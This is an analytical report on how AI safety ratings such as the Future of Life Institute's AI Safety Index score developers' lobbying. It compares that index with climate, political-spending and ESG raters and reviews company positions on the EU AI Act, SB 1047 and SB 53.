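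Policy engagement has a small weight partly because its domain, Information Sharing, has more indicators than any other. Existential Safety has four, so with equal weights each is worth 1/24, two and a half times as much as policy engagement. If the institute averaged all 37 indicators directly, policy engagement would be worth 1/37. The difference follows from how staff grouped the indicators, so it doesn't necessarily mean the institute considers lobbying less important than, say, funding outside safety research.

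But reviewers do not have to use equal weights. The next table shows how much difference their choices could make.

| How reviewers treat policy engagement | Share of overall score | Gain from F to A |
|---|---|---|
| All count the ten indicators equally | 1/60 | 0.07 |
| One of seven looks only at policy; six count equally | About 1/26 | 0.15 |
| All count policy as half of the domain | 1/12 | 0.33 |
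| All look only at policy | 1/6 | 0.67 |

If one reviewer graded the domain on policy alone, policy would have ten times its equal weight in their marks. After those marks were averaged with the marks of six colleagues who weighted the indicators equally, policy's effect would be a little over twice as large as under equal weighting, or a little over three times as large if only four people graded the domain. Even if the whole panel counted policy as half of the domain, a swing from F to A on policy would not close the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic.

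With equal weights, publishing its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a deployed model) counts for as much toward a company's score as reversing its position on every safety bill. Publishing the prompts also upsets fewer of the company's allies, so a company that wants a better score has little reason to start by changing its lobbying.

### Why the printed letters run low

The Future of Life Institute prints a letter grade next to each overall score. In the full report, an A+ corresponds to 4.3, an A to 4.0, an A- to 3.7, a B+ to 3.3 and so on down to F at 0. The key on the institute's web page lists only the five whole letters. The institute describes these values as grade boundaries, and companies appear to need to reach a boundary to get the letter. For example, Anthropic scored 2.66 and got a C+, which starts at 2.3, even though its score was closer to the 2.7 boundary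 for a B-.

| Company | Score | Printed grade | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Rounding to the nearest letter would raise six of the nine companies by one step. Anthropic would have a B-, and only one company would fail instead of three. Rounding down is a legitimate convention, and many universities use it for degree classes. Still, the much-repeated finding that no company scored above a C+ depends on it. (In one passage the institute gives OpenAI a C+ instead of the C in its tables, which is what rounding to the nearest letter would produce.)

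The domain letters also seem to be rounded down. All nine companies have an overall score above the average of their six printed domain letters. Rounding to the nearest letter would make some letters too high and others too low, so the errors would partly cancel out. Meta's letters average 1.05, for example, but its overall score is 1.32, a gap of 0.27. Rounding to the nearest letter could explain a gap of at most about 0.21. A printed B- therefore probably stands for a domain score from 2.7 to just under 3.0.

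Because of these boundaries, a small indicator can sometimes change a company's letter grade. OpenAI is 0.02 short of a C+. With equal weights, a rise of slightly more than one full letter in policy engagement would have been enough to keep its overall grade at the C+ it got in December 2025. Google DeepMind is only 0.01 above the boundary for a C, so a fall of less than one letter in policy engagement could have lowered its overall grade. Anthropic is 0.04 short of the next grade. With equal weights, policy engagement could make up that gap only if reviewers currently rate Anthropic's record there at about a D+ or worse, which is very unlikely given their comments.

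Information Sharing contributes between 0.05 and 0.17 points of Anthropic's 0.38-point overall lead over OpenAI. Anthropic's B+ in this domain stands for 3.3 to 3.7 and OpenAI's B- for 2.7 to 3.0, so the gap is between 0.3 and 1.0 points, and the domain counts for a sixth of the overall score. Governance and Accountability, where Anthropic has a B and OpenAI a C, contributes between about 0.12 and 0.22. Policy engagement accounts for only part of the Information Sharing contribution, and Anthropic is also ahead on openness.

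### Grades and comments in 2026

Anthropic received a B+ for Information Sharing and Public Messaging. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a B-, Meta a D+, and Alibaba Cloud, xAI and Z.ai a D. DeepSeek and Mistral got the lowest grade, a D-. This domain, which includes lobbying, was the best for each of the top three companies, so it raised their overall scores. Their worst was Existential Safety.

The reviewers' comments on regulation were much less favourable than the grades. In its summary of them, the institute credits Anthropic with "generally positive policy engagement" and describes OpenAI and Google DeepMind as having "a more hostile and at times complicated stance toward AI safety regulations". Reviewers singled out OpenAI for changing its position. They mentioned its opposition to SB 53, its later enthusiasm for "reverse federalism" (roughly, letting state laws lead the way to a common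 national standard), its reversal on the Illinois bill within a month, and its connection to Leading the Future.

The institute allows reviewers to use their own expertise as well as the evidence it sends them. The comment about SB 53 shows that they do not rely only on that evidence, because the institute's entry for OpenAI on that bill is "No public stance". Readers therefore cannot tell everything a grade reflects from the published evidence.

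Reviewers saw a gap between what Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, tells the public and how Google acts politically. They called the company "largely uncooperative on policy". They saw a similar gap at xAI between Elon Musk's warnings about AI and the company's silence. They regarded Meta as adversarial towards safety regulation, though they noticed a shift in its attitude to advanced AI after its leadership changed in 2025. Mistral was the most dismissive of the risks.

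These comments match the institute's finding that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI do less for safety than their rhetoric suggests, including on legislation. The institute concluded that the three companies' stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

The institute also advised OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their public-policy positions with their safety commitments. It did not give Meta this advice, although reviewers called Meta's stance adversarial. Perhaps the institute thought Meta had made fewer public commitments that its lobbying could contradict. A company could follow the advice by weakening its commitments, as four of the leading companies have already done with their pledges to pause. The institute presumably doesn't want that, but it did not recommend supporting any particular law.

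The institute instead told DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai to go beyond "passive deference to regulation" and do their own safety research. The reviewers treated obeying the law and leaving everything else to the government as a failure to have a safety strategy, even though it could look like strong support for regulation.

### How a company hostile to regulation earns a B-

Google DeepMind and OpenAI got a B- because reviewers graded a domain in which most of the evidence isn't about policy engagement. The table shows the ten indicators for the four largest American developers, with the reviewers' judgements in the last row.

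| Indicator | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts | Published | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Specification of model behaviour | Published | Published | None | Promised |
| Report to the G7's Hiroshima process | Submitted | Submitted | Submitted | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Signed | Signed | Signed | Declined |
| Seoul safety commitments (2024) | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
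| Institute's survey | Answered | Answered | Answered | Answered |
| Superintelligence Statement | Six staff, no leaders | Four staff, no leaders | Five staff, no leaders | Nobody |
| Incident reporting | Regular misuse reports; procedure for telling authorities | Regular misuse reports; no written duty to tell authorities | One misuse report listed; aims to tell authorities of some risks | Promises some reports to authorities |
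| Leaders on extreme risk | Among the most consistent | Occasional, more optimistic than before | DeepMind's often, Google's not | Muted, but increasing |
| Policy engagement | Generally positive | Hostile, at times complicated | Hostile, "largely uncooperative" | Adversarial |

Google DeepMind has a good record on the voluntary commitments, and its leaders often discuss extreme risk. It also replied to the survey, which is one of the ten indicators. If reviewers gave its conduct on regulation an F and the other nine indicators averaged a B, equal weights would give a domain score of 2.7, a B-. The company could therefore get a B- even if every reviewer took its lobbying into account.

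The same reasoning roughly limits how much weight reviewers can have placed on regulation. Suppose they thought Google DeepMind deserved a D for policy engagement and an average of B+ for the other nine indicators in the domain. To reach 2.7, they could have given policy engagement at most about a quarter of the weight. If the other nine averaged only a B, which seems more likely for a company that publishes neither its system prompts nor a behaviour specification, the limit falls to 15%. The panel therefore probably gave regulation not much more than an equal share, unless reviewers judged Google DeepMind's record less harshly than their comments suggest.

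The evidence on regulation is very similar for Google DeepMind and Meta. Both opposed SB 1047, favoured federal rules over state ones, and belong to a trade association that opposed the Illinois bill. Yet Google DeepMind got a B- and Meta a D+, a difference of between 1.0 and 1.7 points. The reviewers must have based most of that difference on the other indicators. For instance, Google DeepMind signed the EU's Code of Practice and reported to the G7, while Meta refused to sign and did not report.

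One could argue that the B- is fair because the domain mostly measures openness. A company that publishes its letters opposing a bill is open about its position, and readers can judge that position for themselves. A low grade for Information Sharing would be misleading if the company had shared a lot of information.

The Future of Life Institute includes policy engagement in the index because it considers companies' conduct on safety law important, and the title of the domain that covers it includes public messaging. But a reader who sees a B- can't tell that the reviewers considered the company hostile to safety regulation without reading the comments, many pages later. The institute wants the index to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". That pressure is weak on lobbying, because neither the public nor the company can see how much a given position lowered its grade.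 Publishing a separate grade for policy engagement would fix this, although reviewers would then have to agree on how much credit an endorsement deserves.

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the Summer 2026 edition. It had published a fuller safety framework and run more evaluations of its models. Meta belongs to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which was opposing the Illinois bill in May, while staff were still collecting evidence for the index.

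## How do other ratings treat lobbying and policy positions?

The AI Safety Index's reviewers could have marked Meta down for its trade association's fight against the Illinois bill. Most other raters of AI developers don't score political activity, so the same lobbying could not have affected Meta's scores from them. Raters of climate policy and campaign finance have scored companies' political activity for a decade or more. Some grade the side a company takes, while others grade only how much it discloses about its political spending, so a company can do badly on one kind of rating and well on the other.

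### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman kept a page on AI Lab Watch that recorded where the companies stood on SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act, the EU AI Act and federal preemption of state laws. He also ran a scorecard on the site, but he does not appear ever to have given points for advocacy. The July 2025 version at AI Lab Watch (2025) had seven categories, with these weights and scores for the four largest American developers:

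| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% |
| Preventing scheming (a model's hiding its aims from its developer) | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
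| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| Weighted score | 100% | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% |

The scorecard's weights add up to 100% without advocacy. Stein-Perlman had kept advocacy separate from the scorecard from early on. In a post about his page on companies' commitments, he wrote that the Resources section of AI Lab Watch, which also held the advocacy page, was not connected to the scorecard.

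When Stein-Perlman launched his scorecard site in 2024, a commenter from a group that had co-sponsored SB 1047 told him that companies should get points for how they acted on legislation. The commenter said that some companies had been much more antagonistic than others, and that this was probably more informative about a company than most of what the scorecard measured. Stein-Perlman replied that if someone produced a good write-up of the companies' advocacy, he would link to it and might defer to it. He later produced a write-up himself.

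Stein-Perlman does not seem to have explained why the scorecard left advocacy out, but an exchange from the same period suggests some reasons. When a reader asked him to question the companies about their stances on government policy, he replied in *Questions for labs* that regulation "isn't a one-dimensional thing that you're for or against". He imagined running a company that expected the EU AI Act to pass and believed that parts of it added work without adding safety. He might then say publicly that he supported the Act's goals while privately trying to get those parts removed, which would technically be lobbying to weaken the Act.

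Stein-Perlman later added a note calling this reply misleading. He agreed that companies should say more in public about their lobbying, but he was nervous about trying to settle rumours. In a second note, after reading *TIME* and the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, he concluded that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta had privately lobbied to make the EU law worse, and that this was inconsistent with what OpenAI and Altman had said in public. He had faced two obstacles to scoring advocacy: a company may want to weaken a bill for good reasons, and the evidence is often hearsay. Published documents removed the second obstacle in the EU case, but he still did not include his conclusion in the scores.

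The reader who raised the question made a good argument for scoring advocacy. If one company had slightly better internal governance and another had a better effect on how governments regulate AI, the reader would call the second more responsible on net. A scorecard with no points for advocacy cannot reflect the second company's advantage.

Points for advocacy would have changed the ranking very little unless they carried a lot of weight. If Stein-Perlman had added advocacy as an eighth category, given it the same 8% weight as information sharing, and shrunk the others to make room, OpenAI would have needed to beat Google DeepMind by about 42 points on advocacy to overtake it. Meta would have stayed in fourth place even if it had scored perfectly on advocacy and OpenAI had scored zero.

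Stein-Perlman wrote on his site that he endorsed the words more than the numbers and that the weights were largely judgment calls. In the comments on his *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, a reader asked what a score of 100%, or 37%, was supposed to mean. The question is harder to answer for advocacy than for, say, computer security. A perfect score might mean that a company endorsed every safety bill, including the badly drafted ones, or that it endorsed only the good ones, in which case the rater must decide which bills are good.

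A plain record avoids the problem because readers can look up that Meta registered "Concerns" on SB 1047 and decide for themselves how much that matters. But a journalist who wants a ranking will use the scorecard instead. A record also goes out of date quickly. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, before OpenAI endorsed four California bills and Amodei proposed a federal law.

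### SaferAI and the transparency index

SaferAI's raters assess only companies' safety frameworks, so a letter to a governor or a campaign donation cannot change a company's score. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%.

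SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, drew on everything the companies had published. Stelling and colleagues narrowed the scope to frameworks because a framework is a formal commitment, because companies that publish a lot had an advantage, and because documents such as model cards (the reports that accompany a new model) vary too much to compare fairly. Differences in volume could also distort ratings of lobbying. A company with a large public-affairs office produces many consultation replies and a lot of testimony, while a small company may produce almost none, and a rater could mistake this for a difference in attitude.

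A rater of advocacy could still borrow some of SaferAI's method. SaferAI's raters score each criterion from 0% to 100%, and they publish a quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores. They mark down discretionary language, so "we may consider" earns less than "we will". By that standard, Lehane's statement that OpenAI expected to support stronger safety laws would probably score low, and the company's endorsement of a specific bill, SB 813, would score much higher.

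SaferAI's scores also help in judging how much a company gives up by endorsing SB 53. Under that law, California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A vague framework promises little, so there is less for the state to enforce. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "as appropriate" where the company would otherwise have to do something expensive, such as pausing development. A company with such a framework gives up less by endorsing SB 53 than one with a precise framework would.

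Anthropic, which did endorse the bill, had the best framework of the twelve but only about a third of the available marks. (SaferAI scored the company's own safety policy, in a version that Anthropic has since replaced, and not the separate document Anthropic wrote to comply with regulation.)

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose, with one point for each of 100 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) introduced 55 new indicators, partly to look more closely at the companies as organisations, but none of them is about lobbying. The closest gives a point for disclosing the commitments a company has made to government bodies, and another covers coordination with governments after a model's release. Companies get no points for disclosing what they have asked governments to do.

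An indicator on lobbying would suit these researchers' method, though it would be worth only one point in 100. Two of them score every company on every indicator independently, and in 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions before discussing the rest. They would probably agree about as often on whether a developer had published the list of bills it lobbied on and the changes it wanted, but they would agree much less often on whether those changes were good.

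The researchers found that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. This is weak evidence of a link between accepting rules and being open, since the index covers only 13 companies. The project's site, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists the December 2025 edition as current.

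Nobody appears to publish a scorecard that grades AI developers on lobbying alone. One reason may be that before 2026 the large American developers had taken clear positions on only a handful of bills, and the Chinese developers on none. Climate raters, by contrast, have hundreds of companies and decades of legislation to assess.

### How InfluenceMap scores climate lobbying

InfluenceMap is a non-profit think tank that studies how companies influence climate policy. Its database, LobbyMap, has rankings for 1,000 companies and 330 industry associations, according to InfluenceMap's *LobbyMap Scores*.

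Analysts need a benchmark before they can say whether a company is helping or obstructing climate policy. InfluenceMap's *LobbyMap Methodology* bases its benchmark on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. For a given subject, such as carbon taxes or rules on vehicle emissions, the analysts work out what policy would be in line with the science and compare the company's position with that. This lets them give credit to a company that opposes a weak climate bill because it wants a stronger one.

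The analysts then collect evidence from the company's website, replies to government consultations, executives' speeches, investor filings and press coverage. They score each item on a five-point scale from −2 (outright opposition) to +2 (strong support), with 0 for a neutral or mixed position. A letter asking a ministry to delay a particular rule gets its own score, so a general statement from the same company that climate change is serious counts for little.

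From these marks InfluenceMap calculates the figures that Future 500's *Demystifying InfluenceMap* explains for companies:

- the organisation score, which measures how far the company's own lobbying supports or obstructs science-based policy;
- the relationship score, which measures the same for the industry associations it belongs to;
- the performance band, a letter that combines the two;
- engagement intensity, which measures how active the company is, whichever side it is on.

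An association gets an organisation score in the same way as a company, but no relationship score. The combined rating of a company can be written as

rating = (1 − w) × O + w × R

where O is the organisation score, R is the relationship score and w is the weight on the associations. InfluenceMap does not use the same weight for every company. An undated note by InfluenceMap explains that an algorithm sets it partly according to how many associations the company has ties to, so that a small number of ties does not unduly affect the rating.

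The rating is then converted to a letter using the five-point bands in that note. A rating of 95 to 100 is an A+, 90 to 95 an A, 85 to 90 an A−, and so on down to an E− at 25 to 30. Everything below 25 is an F.

The letter grade does not reflect how actively a company engages on policy, which is reported as a separate intensity figure. A company that once wrote a supportive letter to a minister could get the same A as one that has campaigned for carbon pricing for years, and readers can use the intensity figure to distinguish them. Intensity also matters for bad grades, because a very active company with an E is a much bigger obstacle to climate policy than a quiet one with an F.

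To copy this method for AI, a rater would need a substitute for the IPCC. The closest equivalent is the International AI Safety Report, in which a large international group of experts reviews the evidence on risks but does not recommend particular policies. Climate raters can also use the Paris Agreement's target, which nearly every government has accepted, but there is no agreed limit on AI risk. An AI rater's ranking would therefore depend on which policy it used as the benchmark, such as the FRONTIER Act or Casar and Sanders's proposed ban.

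### How the CPA-Zicklin Index scores political spending

The Center for Political Accountability, a US non-profit, publishes the CPA-Zicklin Index with the Zicklin Center for Business Ethics Research at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. They have rated large American companies since 2011, and the index covers the whole S&P 500. The raters need no benchmark because they do not ask which candidates or causes a company supports.

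The CPA-Zicklin Index scores companies on 24 questions worth up to 70 points in total, and converts the score to a percentage. About half of the points are for publishing the company's payments to candidates, parties, super PACs, ballot campaigns, trade associations and politically active non-profits, with names and amounts. The rest are for having a published policy on political spending and for oversight, such as a committee of outside directors that reviews the payments.

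A company gets up to six points for disclosing its payments to trade associations that may use the money for politics. The raters do not look at what those associations say about any bill.

A company can therefore rank near the top of this index while spending heavily to elect opponents of regulation, as long as it publishes the amounts and its directors review them. The index is useful to investors of any political view who want to know where the money went, though some readers will find such a high ranking absurd. It is also hard to accuse the raters of favouring one side, whereas the Future of Life Institute is open to that accusation because it campaigns for AI rules.

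The index covers election spending but not direct lobbying, so a developer's rating would not fall if its own staff spent a year persuading legislators to weaken a safety bill.

### The same company under both methods

Larkfield, a hypothetical AI developer, endorses one state safety bill before the vote, in a blog post and in a letter to the committee. It also pays dues to a trade association that opposes the bill. It publishes its endorsement, its membership and the amount of the dues.

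Suppose an analyst applies InfluenceMap's method, using a benchmark that the bill fully meets. The blog post and the letter each get +2. On a simple conversion, where −2 becomes 0 and +2 becomes 100, Larkfield's organisation score is 100. The association asked the governor to veto the bill, which gets −2, and published a paper arguing for lighter rules, which gets −1. Its average is −1.5, or 12.5 out of 100. If the associations have a weight of 20%, Larkfield's rating is

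0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 12.5 = 82.5

which is a B+. Without the association it would have had an A+, so the membership has cost it 17.5 points and three bands.

The 20% weight is an assumption, and the result depends on it. Larkfield would get 91 (an A) at 10% and 56 (a C−) at 50%. InfluenceMap's rule would probably keep the weight low because there is only one association.

Larkfield gets all 36 points for disclosure on the CPA-Zicklin questions. If it also gets half of the other 34, because its spending policy is short and its board does not review the payments, it scores 53 out of 70, or 76%. Had it kept its dues to the association secret, it would have lost six points and scored 67%.

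So Larkfield's dues count against it on the first method, and its openness about them counts in its favour on the second. Changing one fact at a time shows what each method responds to:

| Larkfield's conduct | InfluenceMap's method | CPA-Zicklin's method |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses the bill, funds the association, discloses everything | 82.5 (B+) | 76% |
| Leaves the association and says so | 100 (A+) | 76% |
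| Hides the dues, and nobody learns of the membership | 100 (A+) | 67% |
| Opposes the bill; everything else as in the first row | 2.5 (F) | 76% |
| Endorses a bill that only partly meets the benchmark | 62.5 (C) | 76% |

The CPA-Zicklin column doesn't show whether Larkfield helped the bill, because the score is the same whether the company backs the bill or fights it. But the third row shows a problem with InfluenceMap's method. Larkfield gets a higher grade by hiding its trade association membership, so a rating of direction can give a company a lower grade for being honest. In practice, many trade associations publish their members' names, which makes membership harder to hide. A company could hide its opposition more easily by giving to a non-profit that keeps its donors secret.

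The organisation score depends heavily on the benchmark. In the last row, the endorsement gets +1, so the score is 75. Larkfield has done the same thing as in the first row, but it is four bands lower because the rater thinks less of the bill.

Larkfield's 100 for its own lobbying also comes from a single endorsement. An intensity score helps by showing how much evidence lies behind a rating. In a simplified measure, the analyst would check ten issues in seven kinds of source, and intensity would be the percentage of those 70 combinations with any evidence. Larkfield has evidence in two, so it would score about 3. A rival that had argued for moderately strict rules in 35 of them, with an average mark of +1, would score 50 for intensity but only 75, a B, for direction. The rival would get the lower letter grade even though it had almost certainly done more to get AI laws passed.

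Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute would have to turn Larkfield's endorsement, its dues and its openness into a single grade.

### What ESG ratings count

Many investors use ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Some rating agencies consider lobbying, mostly companies' disclosure of it, and it makes up a small part of the total score.

S&P Global goes further than most raters. The policy influence section of its annual questionnaire asks companies how much they spent on lobbying, political campaigns and trade associations. It also asks whether their climate lobbying is in line with the Paris Agreement, so on that one subject S&P Global considers what companies lobby for as well as how much they spend. Sustainalytics, part of the research company Morningstar, has considered companies' policies on political involvement. MSCI does not treat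 lobbying as one of the main issues in its ratings, although it assesses business ethics and how well a board oversees the company.

The agencies mainly want to measure risks to a company's finances, so they have little reason to reward support for regulation. A developer that defeats a requirement for outside audits saves money, and an agency concerned with financial risk would mark it down only if the lobbying seemed likely to cause a scandal or bring harsher rules later. Such an agency might even see endorsing a strict bill as a small cost to shareholders.

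ESG ratings are also a poor source on AI developers in particular. Agencies mostly cover companies with listed shares or bonds, such as Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, so a private developer may have no rating. Ratings also cover the whole business. Alphabet's score would reflect its data centres' energy use and its treatment of staff, so any effect of Google's opposition to SB 1047 would be too small to notice. None of the large agencies seems to score companies' positions on AI bills.

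### The schemes compared

In this table, "direction" means which side a company takes on regulation, and "disclosure" means how much it tells the public about its lobbying or political spending.

| Scheme | Direction, disclosure or neither | Trade associations | Public rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Direction, within a grade that also covers openness in general | Yes, as evidence for reviewers | Partly; each reviewer's weights are private |
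| AI Lab Watch | Neither; a separate page records positions | Not in the score | Yes |
| SaferAI | Neither | No | Yes |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Neither; it scores disclosure on other subjects | No | Yes |
| LobbyMap | Direction, with intensity reported separately | Yes, through their own positions | Largely |
| CPA-Zicklin Index | Disclosure and oversight of election spending | Yes, but only the payments to them | Yes |
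| ESG ratings | Mostly disclosure, where they cover lobbying at all | Sometimes | Partly |

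## How have companies' public positions matched their lobbying on particular bills?

A rating of the side a company takes can only be as accurate as the record of what the company did on each bill. For the EU AI Act, journalists obtained documents that show what OpenAI privately asked officials for. For the American bills, the evidence is mostly testimony, letters that the companies published, and positions that committee staff printed. Outsiders know little about what the companies told legislators in meetings. So a company's public and private positions may appear to match only because nobody has obtained a record of the private ones.

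### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's first draft classified AI systems by use. Systems with a "high-risk" use, such as screening job applicants, would have to meet strict requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight. General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly, because the same model can screen applicants or write a poem. Some legislators proposed treating such models as high-risk regardless of use, which would have put the heaviest duties on the companies that build them.

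OpenAI argued against this in private, as the documents that *TIME* obtained show. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, reported that three of the company's staff met Commission officials in June 2022 and raised the worry that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk. In September 2022 the company followed up with a seven-page white paper. It asked for several changes:

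- General-purpose models should not be high-risk by default. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote.
- Legislators should drop an amendment covering systems whose text or images people could mistake for human work, and rely on the Act's labelling rules instead.
- Some uses in education and employment should be exempt, such as drafting job descriptions, or exam questions that a person then checks.
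- Companies should be able to update a system for safety reasons without first going through a long official assessment.

OpenAI got most of what it had lobbied for in the text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023. The text dropped the amendment on human-looking content and added an exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions. It no longer treated general-purpose models as inherently high-risk, and it gave their developers a shorter list of duties, such as assessing risks and disclosing whether they had trained on copyrighted material. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. But Google and Microsoft had asked for something similar, with the strictest duties falling on companies that put AI to a high-risk use, so it is hard to tell whose lobbying worked.

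Given the dates, OpenAI looks less inconsistent than the headline implied. It sent its white paper before it released ChatGPT, and eight months before Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. OpenAI told *TIME* that European policymakers had requested its views, and that both the draft and its own public statements had since changed. A company can also consistently support licensing a few very capable models while opposing strict duties for every general-purpose one. Still, in May 2023, the month of his Senate testimony, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the warning.

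Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, criticized OpenAI for objecting when legislators wanted to make safety measures like its own a legal minimum. OpenAI had described its measures to officials at length and called them industry-leading.

Meta also lobbied privately for lighter duties on general-purpose models, and neither it nor Google seems to have opposed the Act openly. No such lobbying by Anthropic has come to light. Mistral lobbied the French government, which resisted binding rules for these models late in the negotiations.

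The final Act kept general-purpose models in a separate category and added duties for the most powerful, which it identifies partly by whether training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Code of Practice details these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, xAI signed one chapter, and Meta refused. An update to OpenAI's *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024) described the company as actively involved in implementing the law. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all tried to lighten the Act, so a rater who looked only at signatures would see a difference between Meta and the other two that does not appear in their lobbying.

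### California SB 1047

SB 1047 was the strictest of the American bills. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) later summarised its main requirements. Before training a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards, a way to shut the whole system down, and reasonable measures against critical harm. It would also have had to assess the model before release, and could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk. Independent auditors would have checked compliance. If a model caused serious harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety, the state could have fined the developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence.

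The bill included much of what Altman had asked senators for a year earlier: outside audits, safety standards and a public body to oversee them (the Board of Frontier Models). OpenAI opposed it, arguing along with other large technology firms that it would chill the AI economy, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI also argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Altman had proposed a federal agency, so OpenAI was not directly contradicting him, but Congress had no comparable bill for the company to support instead.

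Google opposed the bill and registered its position as "Oppose Unless Amended". Meta also opposed it but registered only "Concerns". A rater using only the filings would have concluded that Meta objected less strongly than Google.

Anthropic's "Support if Amended" position came with a list of changes. Its main request was to narrow the state's power to penalise a company before any harm had occurred. Anthropic preferred to let companies design their own safety plans and to hold them responsible if a catastrophe followed. It also wanted legislators to drop a proposed new agency, the Frontier Model Division. In August 2024 they removed the agency, leaving the smaller board, and limited penalties before harm to cases of imminent risk. Anthropic got much of what it wanted, and the bill was weaker as a result. Anthropic's supporters could argue that the amended bill had a better chance of becoming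 law.

Anthropic then told Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this and some parts still seemed concerning or ambiguous. People have often cited the letter as support. Anthropic's letter was favourable, but it did not include a request that the governor sign the bill. Someone who thinks a bill is slightly better than nothing could reasonably hope for a veto and a better bill the next year.

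A year later, Anthropic was harsher about SB 1047. In its letter supporting the next bill, which was narrower, it criticized "the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". The contrast was useful for praising the new bill. Both letters are consistent with Anthropic wanting disclosure rules and being wary of rules about how to build models.

Musk gave the clearest support of any developer's chief executive. Shortly before the final votes, he said on X that California should probably pass the bill, which would have applied to xAI if the company trained a large enough model. But he was speaking for himself, and writing a post takes much less work than filing a position with a committee.

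Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security, and that it applied strict standards even to those models' most basic uses. But he agreed with the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he did not accept the companies' argument that California should stay out of the matter. He appointed a group of experts to advise on a replacement.

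### California SB 53

Wiener based SB 53 on that group's report. The bill required safety frameworks and incident reports from large developers, along with a published risk summary for each new model. It did not let the state stop a release. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* called it the "watered-down successor" to SB 1047.

Legislators weakened the bill further before the final vote. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published two analyses of the bill, which together show most of what changed. The first analysis (2025) proposed strengthening the July text, in particular by adding independent audits, but legislators had removed the audits by September.

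| Provision | Before the last amendments | Text of 5 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Annual revenue above which the main duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Theft of a model, or unauthorised access to it | Always a critical incident | Only if someone dies or is injured |
| Loss of control of a model | A critical incident if it causes death, injury or damage to property | Only if someone dies or is injured |
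| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Published | Summaries sent to the state in confidence |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on these risks |
| Who can change which developers the law covers | The Attorney General, by regulation | The legislature, on a state department's advice |
| Deaths or serious injuries that make a risk "catastrophic" | More than 100 | More than 50 |

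Only the last change in the table made the bill stricter. The committee's staff wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, but did not say which opponent had asked for which change. Removing audits went against the advice of the governor's expert group, which had stressed independent evaluation.

Anthropic endorsed the bill and sent the committee a letter. Anthropic's description of the bill mentions confidential summaries of the risks from models used internally, which legislators introduced in the September amendments, so it was supporting the weakened text. In July, the committee's summary of the bill's supporters had named advocacy groups but no developers. Anthropic wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". The bill therefore seems to have required little change from Anthropic,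 although the company also argued that without a law, competition might push developers to cut back their safety programmes.

OpenAI instead asked Governor Newsom, in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), to treat a developer as complying with California's requirements if it signed the EU's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had announced a week earlier that it would sign the code, and it was already working with CAISI, the federal testing body. Under the proposal, the company would have met California's requirements without doing anything more, and California would have had little left to enforce against it. Lehane did not name SB 53 or say that OpenAI opposed it.

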